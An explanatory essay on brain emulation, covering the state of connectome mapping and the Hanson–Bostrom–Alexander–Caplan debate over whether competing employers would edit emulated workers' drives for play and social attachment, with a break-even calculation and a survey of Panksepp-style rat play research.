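# Play and Social Attachment in Brain Emulations: Would an Employer Edit Them Out, and What Would Be Lost?

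## Brain emulations and employers who could edit them

A brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. To make one, researchers would have to scan a brain finely enough to trace its cells and their connections, work out how those cells affect one another, and run the resulting model on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Emulations still interest economists and philosophers because an employer could copy a worker who exists as a file, run her faster or slower, and perhaps alter her mind to suit the job. Play and social attachment are obvious candidates for editing, since both take time and attention that could go into work.

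### What makes a model an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

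The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit a mind. Suppose the diarist is an accountant who often writes that she misses her sister. A firm could filter such sentences out of the diary model's output, and there might be nothing more to remove. An emulation of the accountant would produce the sentence through the same chain of events that produced it in her brain, so the emulation could still miss her sister after the firm filtered the sentence out.

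Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum for calling a model an emulation. The model needs a complete and verified wiring diagram, a variety of cell types, connections that can grow and disappear, and interacting systems of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. These neuromodulators include the brain's own opioids, which have a part in both play and attachment. A model without these opioids would be easier to build, but it would probably not be the same person as the accountant.

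### How far the work has got

Most of the recent progress has come from work on the fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents the full wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, which makes it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

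A wiring diagram doesn't contain all the information needed to model a working brain. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) lists what is missing, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Modellers fit these values to data or guess them. In an influential 2024 model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and scaled every connection by one constant, which they found by trial and error. This crude model still reproduced some of the circuit activity behind feeding and grooming.

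In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (March 2026), the company Eon Systems described connecting that model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Some people at the company called this uploading, which drew a sharp response. *The digital sphinx* describes a different brain-and-body model, trained until it moved convincingly to show how little convincing movement proves about the brain inside. Eon acknowledges that its engineers chose by hand how brain signals translate into movement, that they used a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and that separately trained controllers do the actual walking. More recent work, such as *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), tries to produce behaviour from the wiring without such training.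 Mineault concluded in September that "we have not uploaded flies", and that seems right.

A living fly responds differently to sugar when it is hungry than when it is full, and arousal, mating and learning also alter its responses. Eon Systems reports that its fly model largely lacks internal states of this kind. This gap bears directly on play and attachment because drives are internal states, so an editor would find hardly any drives to turn down in today's best animal model.

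Simulations of larger brains have matched them in size but have not copied any individual's wiring. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team from the Seattle institute and several Japanese institutions ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer, and built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than from one mouse. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the numbers of a human brain. But it started from magnetic resonance images, which are too coarse to show single synapses, and a program filled in the wiring to fit, so the simulation has no one's memories. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about one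 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. By 2025, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and a human emulation "a few decades". Mapping may go faster than that. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing errors. Better AI tracing reduces the cost of correction, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that it has already brought this down to about the cost of imaging for small volumes of mammalian brain. AI tracing does less to help researchers learn how the mapped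 neurons behave. No method yet records every neuron's individual signals across a whole brain in any animal, and without such recordings modellers have to infer what much of the wiring does.

### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) gives the fullest account of what an economy of emulations would be like. He assumes that emulations, which he calls "ems", are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and then applies standard social science to the result.

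If the accountant agreed to a scan at the height of her career, anyone with permission and spare hardware could run another copy of her, with the same training and her memories up to the moment of copying. If a copy earned ten times what her computing cost, people would profit by running more copies. These would compete for the same bookkeeping, so the wage would fall until another copy was barely worth running. Hanson expects almost all wages to drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once employers can choose among some 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful mental adjustments. He adds that this poverty need not involve hunger, pain or sickness, and that emulations would spend their leisure in very comfortable virtual surroundings. They would have little leisure, however, since he suggests a working day of perhaps 12 subjective hours, meaning hours as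 the emulation experiences them.

In Hanson's picture, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that employers create at the start of the working day and retire or delete by its end. Many of their tasks take about an hour. If a copy of the accountant runs for 24 hours and works for 12, the firm pays for two hours of computing per hour of accounts. If the copy instead starts rested and ends when the task is done, the firm pays for little more than one. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but whatever the spur would have learned from the job is lost.

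The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of Hanson's work, describes an extreme version. One accountant takes a holiday every day, while each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of holidays, and at any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's accountants are at their desks. Arrangements like this complicate the case for editing out play, because they already remove nearly all the hours it takes up. A copy who lives for one working hour has no leisure time to cut. An editor could recover only the attention that wanders during that hour, and the time that the few longer-lived copies, from whom the short-lived "spurs" are made, spend on play.

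Hanson does not expect the accountant's employer to redesign her. Copying a brain requires much less understanding than improving one, and he thinks brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so he allows only "a limited set of tweaks". But a firm with a thousand copies could try a thousand changes and keep whichever one raised output, without learning why it worked. Employers might therefore be able to change emulations somewhat more than Hanson allows, though trial and error would find small adjustments more easily than large reorganisations.

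Hanson also doesn't think competition would favour loners. He expects the most productive emulations to tend to be married, extraverted and agreeable, and often to work in teams that employers copy together. He thinks demand for romantic pair-bonds would probably persist. Bostrom has warned of the opposite outcome, and Alexander predicts it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that existing behaviours and parts of the mind arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to throw them out.

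Hanson assumes that emulations will arrive while other artificial intelligence is still less than halfway to human abilities, so employers would have a reason to pay for emulated labour. In 2026 the order looks reversed. AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work, including some of the programming for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, while a human emulation is probably still decades away.

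The question of what an employer would do to the accountant arises wherever there is an emulation, someone who pays for her computing and can change her, and enough competition for small savings to matter. It doesn't require the rest of the economy Hanson describes.

### Four ways to get more work out of an accountant

A working definition of play is repeated behaviour that is rewarding in itself, does not fully serve its apparent purpose, and appears when an animal is relaxed. The accountant's lunch-break card game, with matchsticks as stakes, is play. Social attachment is a lasting bond to a particular individual whose presence is comforting and whose absence is distressing. The accountant is attached to her sister. Her sister's calls calm her, and she would worry if she heard nothing for a week.

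An employer may see slack in an emulated worker's play and social attachments, meaning time, attention or brain activity that the firm could take away without lowering her output. The crudest way to remove it is deprivation, which requires no knowledge of the brain. The firm allows her no card games and no calls, and she works until the copy ends. Her mind hasn't been changed, so she still wants both.

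The firm could also scan someone else. The people willing to be scanned may include an equally skilled accountant who never cared for games and is content alone, and the firm could make any number of copies of her. This alters nobody's mind either. The sociable accountant loses the job, but the copies keep everything the solitary accountant had.

If the firm wants to keep the accountant it has, it can reduce her drive by weakening whatever signal makes her seek out a game or her sister's voice. She would seek them less often, but she might still enjoy a card game if a colleague invited her to play, depending on which signal the firm had weakened and by how much. If the firm regretted the change, it could go back to an earlier copy, since Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one every five subjective minutes.

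The firm can instead delete the capacity, which is the ability to want, do and enjoy the thing at all. The accountant would know the rules of the card game but see no reason to play. She would remember her sister and could describe her accurately, but would feel nothing whether or not her sister called. This edit is removal, which takes away the drive along with the capacity, so she has no desire left to be frustrated.

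An employer could edit the simulated brain to weaken the drive for play and company, or to delete the capacity for them. Denying a worker time for them, or choosing a different person to emulate, is ordinary management, since employers of biological people already limit free time and choose whom to hire. Discussions of emulated workers often fail to separate the edits from the management choices. An animal raised alone in a laboratory still has its drive for company, so its distress is good evidence about the effects of deprivation but much weaker evidence about an emulated accountant who no longer has that drive.

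### Gain and loss

Whether an edit harms the accountant depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers have three main answers.

- Hedonism: her life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering.
- Desire theories: it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.
- Objective list theories: some things, perhaps friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

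All three can give grounds for condemning a firm that keeps the accountant from the sister she misses. They are more likely to differ about a firm that deletes the drive that makes her miss her sister, because she would then neither suffer from the absence nor want it to end.

Whether an employer would gain by removing play and attachment, after counting what they contribute to the work, is a separate question from whether the emulation would be worse off without them. An edit could be profitable and do an emulated accountant no harm, or it could make her both worse off and worse at her job. If a firm edits an emulation before copying it, every copy it runs will have the same result.

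## The argument for removing play and attachment

The case for editing an emulated worker such as the accountant has four premises.

1. Play and social attachment cost her time and computing.
2. A trained adult copy needs neither of them to produce its output.
3. An editor can remove both without damaging anything the work depends on.
4. Employers who make a profitable edit displace those who don't.

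If all four premises hold, competition eventually leaves a workforce that never wants to play and never misses anyone. No single writer makes the argument in exactly this form. Most of it comes from Bostrom and Alexander, and Hanson accepts more of the premises than one might expect, though he rejects the conclusion. The first and fourth premises come first here because they rest mostly on economics, with some field biology. The evidence on the second and third, from brain research, deprivation experiments and animal breeding, comes later.

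### All work and no fun

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy jokes, games, friendship and parenting for their own sake, and they evolved these tastes because they helped their ancestors. Bostrom asks why we should expect these tastes to keep helping. The fittest workers of the future might do nothing but repetitive drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They might still be conscious, but their lives would contain little that we would want in our own. Bostrom argues that we have no good grounds for ruling out this outcome, though he doesn't predict it.

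Play might survive as a signal of fitness, like the peacock's tail. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry such a tail, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. A person who jokes, dances and throws parties may likewise show that she has wits and energy to spare. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that this would protect play. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and emulations reproduce by copying. Some have no obvious value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth. More direct evidence may also become available. A lender today judges an applicant by her bank statements rather than her watch, and an auditor who could inspect an emulation directly might certify her abilities using far fewer resources than a social life requires.

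*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that the owners of capital would give their workers whichever mood earned the most money, since mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Bostrom doesn't know which mood that would be. It could be "joyful eagerness", which the workers would enjoy, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Most people today report being fairly happy, but he thinks this is weak evidence, because a temperament that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna need not suit a modified emulation.

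Hanson considered a related edit. Sex takes time and attention, and emulations don't need it to reproduce, so in *The Age of Em* he suggests that they might suppress it with a change similar in effect to castration, perhaps a reversible one. He allows that some such change might greatly reduce the desire for sex and romantic pair bonds without lowering output, and that many of the most productive emulations might accept it. But he thinks this unlikely, at least early on, because pair bonding is so deeply rooted in human nature. He points out that eunuchs often wanted to marry. He is also discussing romantic bonds, and emulations who choose the change for themselves. The change might not weaken other attachments, such as those between siblings.

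Alexander expects employers to adopt this edit "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em". As a psychiatrist, he can already suppress a patient's sexual desire with enough Paxil, a common antidepressant. He then describes two stronger edits. One is a permanent dose of something like Adderall, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, that acts only on the brain areas where it sharpens focus. The other gives the employer a switch for the worker's reward centres. A worker with both might never think about anything except the task, and would never want to. Such emulations, he writes, "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny". In another essay, reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, he lists "love, family, art, hobbies" among the things that competition would remove once people could edit minds.

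### Hiring people who don't need editing

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks employers could skip the editing. They would copy only a tiny, hand-picked set of people, so he asks in a review for Econlib why they wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". They would have reason to, he argues in a later Econlib exchange (2016), because docile workers cost their owners less to control. In a shorter Econlib assessment, he calls it silly to discuss emulations' love lives.

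Caplan's version doesn't need the third premise because it involves no editing, but it does require someone who is superb at the job and cares for little else. A firm that can make any number of copies wants the single best accountant it can scan. If one first-rate accountant in a hundred is as solitary as Caplan imagines, a firm that insists on solitude rules out the other 99, and the best of the hundred is probably among them. The solitary accountant's docility would have to make up for the difference in skill.

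In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that emulations may be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and he thinks they still had plenty in common with us. But he takes the most productive people now alive as the best guide to emulations, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he writes that the ones he knows are nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, found none that favoured robot-like workers, and asked Caplan for some that did. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan pointed him to research on the economics of slavery, but that he read it and found no support for the claim that robot-like workers are more productive.

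Hanson has the better evidence here, but it comes from an economy in which workers have to win their own clients and allies. A firm gives its copy of the accountant invoices to process, so the copy doesn't have to find work. Some of the traits that made the original successful may have helped her get work more than they helped her do it.

### Play near subsistence

In his main defence of play, in *Play Will Persist*, Hanson points out that foragers and farmers played a great deal even though they lived near subsistence, as he expects emulations to. Birds, turtles, lizards, fish and some invertebrates also play, and nearly all animals live in competitive conditions. Humans play a lot because we keep juvenile traits into adulthood. Play feels useless to us because we do it when we feel safe and stop when something serious happens. But Hanson argues that an activity that uses so many resources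 must also bring large benefits, or natural selection would not have kept it in so many species.

Hanson suggests that play lets animals practise familiar skills and discover new ones, and that it also lets people show loyalty, build trust, establish rank, and hint at things they would rather not say outright. Emulations would have a use for all of this, so he "can't see much doubt" that they would play nearly as much as people have throughout history in the early period, though he offers no assurance about the indefinite future.

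The argument relies heavily on the claim that play uses energy and puts animals in danger. Hanson supports this with two figures quoted from a *New York Times Magazine* article by the journalist Robin Marantz Henig (2008). Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on play, and a researcher saw sea lions kill 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing immediately before the attack.

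The seal figure comes from fieldwork that Robert Harcourt published in 1991. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi report in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea* that he recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on young fur seals. Twenty-six ended in a kill, and 85 per cent of those kills happened while the pups were playing in tidal pools. The 85 per cent is a share of deaths, so it doesn't show how much danger play adds. If pups spent 85 per cent of their time in the pools playing, an hour of play would be no more dangerous than an hour of anything else they did there.

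The source of the calorie range is unclear, but measurements of single species fall towards its lower end. Rats spend 2 to 3 per cent of their daily energy on play. Martin (1984), in *The time and energy costs of play behaviour in the cat*, found that kittens aged 10 to 12 weeks spent 9 per cent of their time playing, which used about 4 per cent of their daily energy, and at most 9 per cent. Martin concluded, almost the opposite of Hanson, that if play uses so little energy, its energy use gives us little reason to think it must do something important.

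Other evidence does suggest that young animals gain something from play. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi describe research on Assamese macaques in which the juveniles that did the most running and climbing play grew less. Natural selection might well have reduced this play if it had no benefit. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* reports that young wild orangutans at Tuanan, in Borneo, played together slightly less when fruit was scarce but never stopped completely, even during long shortages. Brown bear cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive their first year, as *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal Pups* mentions, although healthier cubs may simply have played more.

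### What helps a bear cub may not help a firm

Most of this evidence concerns the young. *The practicality of practice*, which models what play is for, cites the biologist Gordon Burghardt's suggestion that play is common in young mammals because their mothers provide a reliable supply of milk. A species can therefore live close to subsistence while its playful young are comparatively well fed. The accountant had her childhood before the scan, so every copy already has whatever she learned from playground games, and the firm doesn't have to pay for copies to learn it.

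Play also has different drawbacks for an emulation. Predators can't catch her while she is distracted. Calories are a poor measure of what her employer loses when she plays cards, because simulating her brain takes about as much computing then as when she works. Her employer pays for the time she spends playing. *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques, Macaca thibetana* reports that play takes up to 18 per cent of an infant's day and 10 per cent of a juvenile's in several social mammals. These figures measure time, but an adult accountant may play much more or much less.

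Another weakness in the historical part of Hanson's argument is that past employers could not edit their workers. A medieval landowner could forbid his labourers to dance, but he could not remove their wish to dance by breeding or surgery within his lifetime. Play survived competition among such employers, but that is only weak evidence that it would survive competition among employers who could edit workers. Natural selection can alter drives over enough generations, and it has not always preserved play. According to one of the passages Hanson quotes in favour of play, many groups of animals later reduced it or lost it.

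Some of the benefits Hanson lists would also go to the worker rather than the employer. The firm gains if the accountant finds a quicker way to reconcile accounts while playing with a spreadsheet, but if she uses banter to establish that she outranks the accountant at the next desk, she gains at his expense and the firm gets nothing. Natural selection would favour both habits, while an employer would pay only for the first. Play-deprivation experiments have some bearing on the separate question of whether a trained adult's work would get worse without play.

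### Repairing a mind or cutting parts out

In his reply to Alexander, Hanson supports his case for repairing evolved habits with examples from office life. Workers who take breaks get more done, apparently whether or not they lack motivation. A wandering mind neglects the task at hand but may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help form and sustain relationships. Hanson also cites Alexander himself, who holds a demanding job and still writes long essays, and doubts that drugs to suppress sexual thoughts and wandering attention would make him much more productive.

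The need for breaks limits how much time an employer could save by removing play. Alexander's review quotes Hanson's estimate that mental performance drops by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest, so roughly a tenth of the working day has to be rest. If the accountant plays cards during a ten-minute break, removing her wish to play saves no time, because she would still need the break.

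The point about relationships supports Hanson less. When a sociable worker wins promotion over a colleague who only did the accounts, the firm may have promoted the wrong person. Friendships that improve a team's output would support him more, but the research on them will have to show how large the effect is.

Hanson also has an answer to Bostrom's auditors. In *The Future of Sex*, he argues that most complex minds have no single place where an inspector could look up their loyalties. Others have to infer those loyalties from behaviour, often by testing it, and human courtship offers many ways to do this. He therefore expects our distant descendants to use adapted forms of attachment, jealousy and intimacy to choose long-term partners, long after they stop needing sex to reproduce.

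But a firm that owns copies can test loyalty in a way no suitor could. It can offer a copy of the accountant a bribe, watch what she does, delete that copy and repeat the test with a larger bribe. The results will apply fairly well to every other copy that starts from the same saved state, but less well once those copies have spent years apart. The instincts Hanson describes would therefore be most useful to long-lived emulations whose partners can't test them this way.

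His engineering point is sounder, since nobody would design a mind from scratch if a working one were available. But an employer who wants less play could try turning down one signal and leaving the rest of the mind as it was. Whether the rest would still work depends on how much it shares with play and attachment. When a reader of Caplan's review proposed removing emulations' self-awareness, Hanson replied that we know of no part an editor could cut to do this while leaving the rest intact. The reader answered that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely understand it much better than we do. Economics can't settle this disagreement, which is about the third premise.

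### How much time an employer would save

Suppose the accountant spends a share *s* of her running time on play and socializing and works for the rest. The firm gets 1 − *s* hours of work from each hour of computing. If an edit removes her drives to play and socialize, the firm gets a full hour. The firm therefore gains from the edit only if her output per working hour stays above 1 − *s* times its old level.

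Suppose, for illustration, that she runs for ten hours a day, spends two of them on cards and her sister's calls, and checks ten invoices an hour in the other eight. The share *s* is then 20 per cent, and the firm gets 80 invoices a day. After the edit she works all ten hours, so the firm gains even if the edit slows her down, provided she still checks more than eight invoices an hour, or 80 per cent of her old rate.

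Alexander's arrangement of one rested original and 1,000 copies changes the result completely. If the original rests for eight hours and each copy works for 16, the rest takes 8 hours out of 16,008, so *s* is about 0.05 per cent. Each copy's share of it is 29 seconds. The same calculation for other numbers of copies gives these results:

| Copies made after each rest | Share of running time spent resting | Output per hour needed for the edit to break even |
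|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 99.95% |

With 1,000 copies, an edit that slowed the accountant by a tenth of one per cent would lose more time than it saved. The firm would need a very careful trial to detect a loss that small. The table also overstates the saving, because it counts all eight hours as play and company. The accountant would sleep for some of them, and she would still need that sleep after the edit.

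This arrangement suits work that a copy can finish in one shift and then forget. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson notes that many workers learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. An accountant who handles the same client for years has to keep her memories, so the firm can't restart her each morning from the same rested state. Her *s* might stay near 20 per cent, and the first premise would hold much as it does for a biological employee.

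### What the copies bring to their desks

A copy who starts work rested may still think about her sister. If those thoughts take up one minute in each hour, the firm loses about 1.7 per cent of the copy's working time, more than 30 times what it could save by abolishing the original's rest. Some wandering thoughts may be useful, as Hanson says, but worrying about a sister's illness is unlikely to help the copy find a mistake in the accounts. The wish to play can also interrupt work, such as when a bored copy makes a game of the invoices.

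Grief could cost the firm more. If the sister dies, every copy the firm makes after the accountant hears the news starts its shift in mourning. The firm could go back to a copy it saved before the death, but it would lose whatever the accountant had learned since. It would also have to hide the death from her or tell her again. If it hid the death, a long-lived copy would soon ask why her sister had stopped calling.

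Attachment can also divide a worker's loyalty. An accountant who audits the company where her sister works has a reason to overlook irregularities. A rival who can't bribe her might threaten her sister. Copies who spend a shift together may grow fond of one another and might resist when the firm tries to delete them. But attachment can also help the employer if it makes the accountant care about her team or her clients.

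These distractions come from the drives for play and attachment, so the firm can't remove them by rearranging the accountant's hours. Cancelling her sister's calls would probably make her think about her sister more. Weakening the attachment might help, and so might scanning someone who never had a close family. Nobody has measured how much attention an emulation would lose this way, but an employer of short-lived copies would care more about that than about the length of a lunch break.

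### Whether competition would force the edit

Hanson and Caplan both accept something close to the fourth premise. They expect competition to drive a search for the most productive combination of people, mental adjustments, training and working habits. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander suggested that the search might pay off quickly. If an edited emulation did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers who found the edit could charge 5 per cent of the copies' wages to license it.

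But the premise applies only to profitable edits. If removing attachment saved 0.05 per cent of an accountant's time but made her 2 per cent slower, the same competition would drive out the firms that made the edit. Alexander and Hanson disagree mainly about what play and attachment contribute to work, and competition would favour firms that acted on the correct view.

The pressure to make the edit also depends on how strong the competition is. Even the low wages Hanson expects could leave some employers or emulations with money to spare. A firm with a comfortable profit margin would not close for failing to save 29 seconds a shift. A saving of 10 per cent would be much harder to ignore, especially if every rival could buy the same edit.

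The people employers want to scan would have some say at first. Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brain, so a volunteer would want some assurance about how others would treat her emulation. Many good accountants might refuse if they knew the firm meant to delete their love for their families. But the firm needs only one to agree, because it can copy her as often as it likes. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would gladly give up leisure if this let them make more copies of themselves.

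Displaced emulations would not necessarily die out. Bostrom distinguishes between a group that loses its resources and dies out and one that survives as a shrinking share of the population. An unedited accountant who owned her hardware could go on playing cards for centuries without winning another contract, as long as nobody took the hardware. Bostrom doubts that such holdouts could protect their property indefinitely. He proposes a "singleton", a single highest authority with no outside competitors, that could use taxes, subsidies and bans to make sure that beings who still enjoy their lives are not outcompeted. He thinks a country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals, but that would happen only if the edits it discouraged made workers more productive.

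## What play is and how the brain produces it

The argument's third premise is that an editor could remove play without damaging the accountant's work. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as play and which parts of the brain produce it. Biologists long struggled to define play. Most people can see that a puppy is playing, but mainly because it behaves much as we do when we play. That resemblance is little help in judging whether a turtle is playing, or an adult working at a spreadsheet.

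### Five criteria

The working definition of play used so far condenses five criteria that Burghardt (2010) uses in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* to identify play without guessing at an animal's feelings. A behaviour must meet each criterion in at least one respect.

1. It is not fully functional where it occurs, so at least part of it does nothing for the animal's survival at the time.
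2. The animal does it voluntarily, for pleasure or for its own sake. Any one of these is enough, since nobody can easily tell whether a fish is having fun.
3. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour. It may be incomplete, exaggerated or clumsy, or appear earlier in life than the serious version.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed form.
5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free of serious stress, although mild boredom or loneliness may encourage it.

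Burghardt had studied young reptiles for years without seeing anything he thought was play. According to *UT professor defines play, discovers even turtles need recess* (2010), he changed his mind when he saw Pigface, a softshell turtle at the National Zoo in Washington, batting a basketball around. The criteria also cover adults. *The (Neuro)science Behind Play*, an essay from the American museum PEM, describes adult Japanese monkeys that collect stones, bang them on the ground and throw them in the air just as young ones do. Burghardt counts much adult human behaviour as play, including doodling and gourmet cooking.

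### A kitten, a footballer and a programmer

A well-fed kitten throws a dead mouse into the air, pounces on it and lets it go. The mouse doesn't need killing, and the kitten skips the last step of a hunt, which is eating. If the kitten keeps doing this, the behavior meets all five criteria. If a hungry kitten throws the mouse twice and then eats it, the behavior is much closer to feeding, even if the throws look the same.

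A professional footballer runs and kicks much as he did when he was a boy, but he now does it for wages and has to turn up on Saturday. A match that decides whether he keeps his contract probably fails the fifth criterion, because he is under too much stress. The psychologist Peter Gray argues in *#2. What Exactly Is Play?* that players have to choose and direct their own actions, so an activity that a coach directs is at best partly play. Burghardt says that "for the luckiest people, their work is itself play", provided it meets the five criteria. The footballer's kickabout after training would meet both men's definitions.

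The programmer is the hardest case. She spends an afternoon making the firm's billing software print invoices in the shape of a snowflake. Nobody asked her to, the result is useless for billing, and she skips the testing she would do on real work, so this is play. A week later she uses the same trick to fix a layout that has annoyed customers for years. The first criterion concerns what a behaviour does at the time, so an activity can be play and still be useful later. An employer who treats all play as wasted time would miss the connection between the afternoon and the repair.

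Play also differs from related activities that an employer might want to keep. If the accountant opens an unfamiliar program and clicks on each menu to see what it does, she is exploring, and she will stop when she knows. If she then makes the charts change colour in time to music, she is playing. Leisure is time free of obligations, and she may spend it sleeping rather than playing. She can also enjoy a difficult set of accounts without playing, because every step serves the job. A careful edit would remove her play but keep her curiosity and her enjoyment of accounting. Researchers have had to interfere with the brain to find out whether it produces these separately.

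### Panksepp's method

Much of this research goes back to Jaak Panksepp, an Estonian-born American neuroscientist. In the interview *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play* (Panksepp, 2010), he recalls that he trained in clinical psychology, found that clinicians knew very little about human emotions, and turned to animals because nobody could do the necessary experiments on people. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes his three methods: passing weak electric currents into deep parts of the brain to see what behaviour they set off, giving drugs that changed the brain's chemistry, and destroying small areas to see what the animal could no longer do.

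In his doctoral research, Panksepp applied electric current to different places in rats' brains. In some places it made a rat attack another rat in a rage, and in others it made the rat quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. When he let the rats control the current, they worked to turn off the stimulation that produced rage and to turn on the stimulation that produced the quiet bite. He concluded that the first felt bad and the second felt good, and he went on using what an animal will work for as his main evidence about its feelings.

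Panksepp eventually listed seven emotional systems, which he called SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. The capitals distinguish the brain systems from the everyday words. He held PLAY responsible for the wrestling and chasing of young mammals, and Davis and Montag suggest that it carries over into adult teasing and joking. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet say with much confidence how many separate emotional systems there are.

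Most play experiments use young rats, because rats wrestle readily and need no training. A researcher usually keeps a rat alone for some hours first, which makes it keener to play. Panksepp compared this drive to hunger and thirst. When a partner arrives, the rat lunges for the back of its neck. The partner often rolls onto its back with the first rat standing over it, a position researchers call a pin. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2022), in *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, explain how to tell this from a real fight. A playing rat nuzzles its partner's neck, while an aggressive one bites the flanks and rump. Rats play most in their fourth and fifth weeks of life and less from puberty on, though adults still play. Nearly everything below comes from juvenile rats, so someone editing an emulation of an adult human would have to guess how much of it applies.

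### Play without a cortex

Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, from newborn rats and watched them play a few weeks later. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did, and for less time. The difference in pinning disappeared when a rat without a neocortex played with an intact one. The rats' drive to play had evidently survived the surgery, since their play looked normal and was just as vigorous, and they invited partners to play as often as intact rats did.

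Davis and Montag add that Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch a pair of young rats for half an hour and say which one had lost its cortex. Most chose the intact rat. With only one pair of rats and 16 observers, this was more a demonstration than an experiment.

The effects of damage to the cortex depended on its location. Rats without the frontal cortex pinned as often as usual but more briefly. Rats without the parietal cortex, which includes areas that process touch, pinned 65 per cent less, although they pounced on their partners' backs about as often as before. Numbing the upper back with a local anaesthetic made intact rats pin less and rats with parietal damage stop pinning altogether. The rats with parietal damage probably still wanted to play but missed the cue to roll over, because they could hardly feel a partner at the neck.

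A much smaller injury had a greater effect on the drive to play. Davis and Montag describe experiments in which Stephen Siviy and Panksepp damaged a small region of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Pinning fell by 73 per cent, close to the effect of parietal damage, but these rats also invited play less often. An editor who only counted games could easily confuse the two results. If an edit cut the accountant's card games by two-thirds, it might have removed her interest in cards or made her bad at reading the other players.

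The 1994 experiment is a limited guide to editing. The surgeons operated on newborns, whose brains still had time to adapt, while an editor would change an adult brain. The cortex also affects how well a rat plays. Pellis and colleagues report that rats need the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to adjust their play to what a partner does and to who the partner is. A card game involves rules, memory and bluffing, so it presumably depends on the cortex far more than wrestling does.

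### Tickling rats

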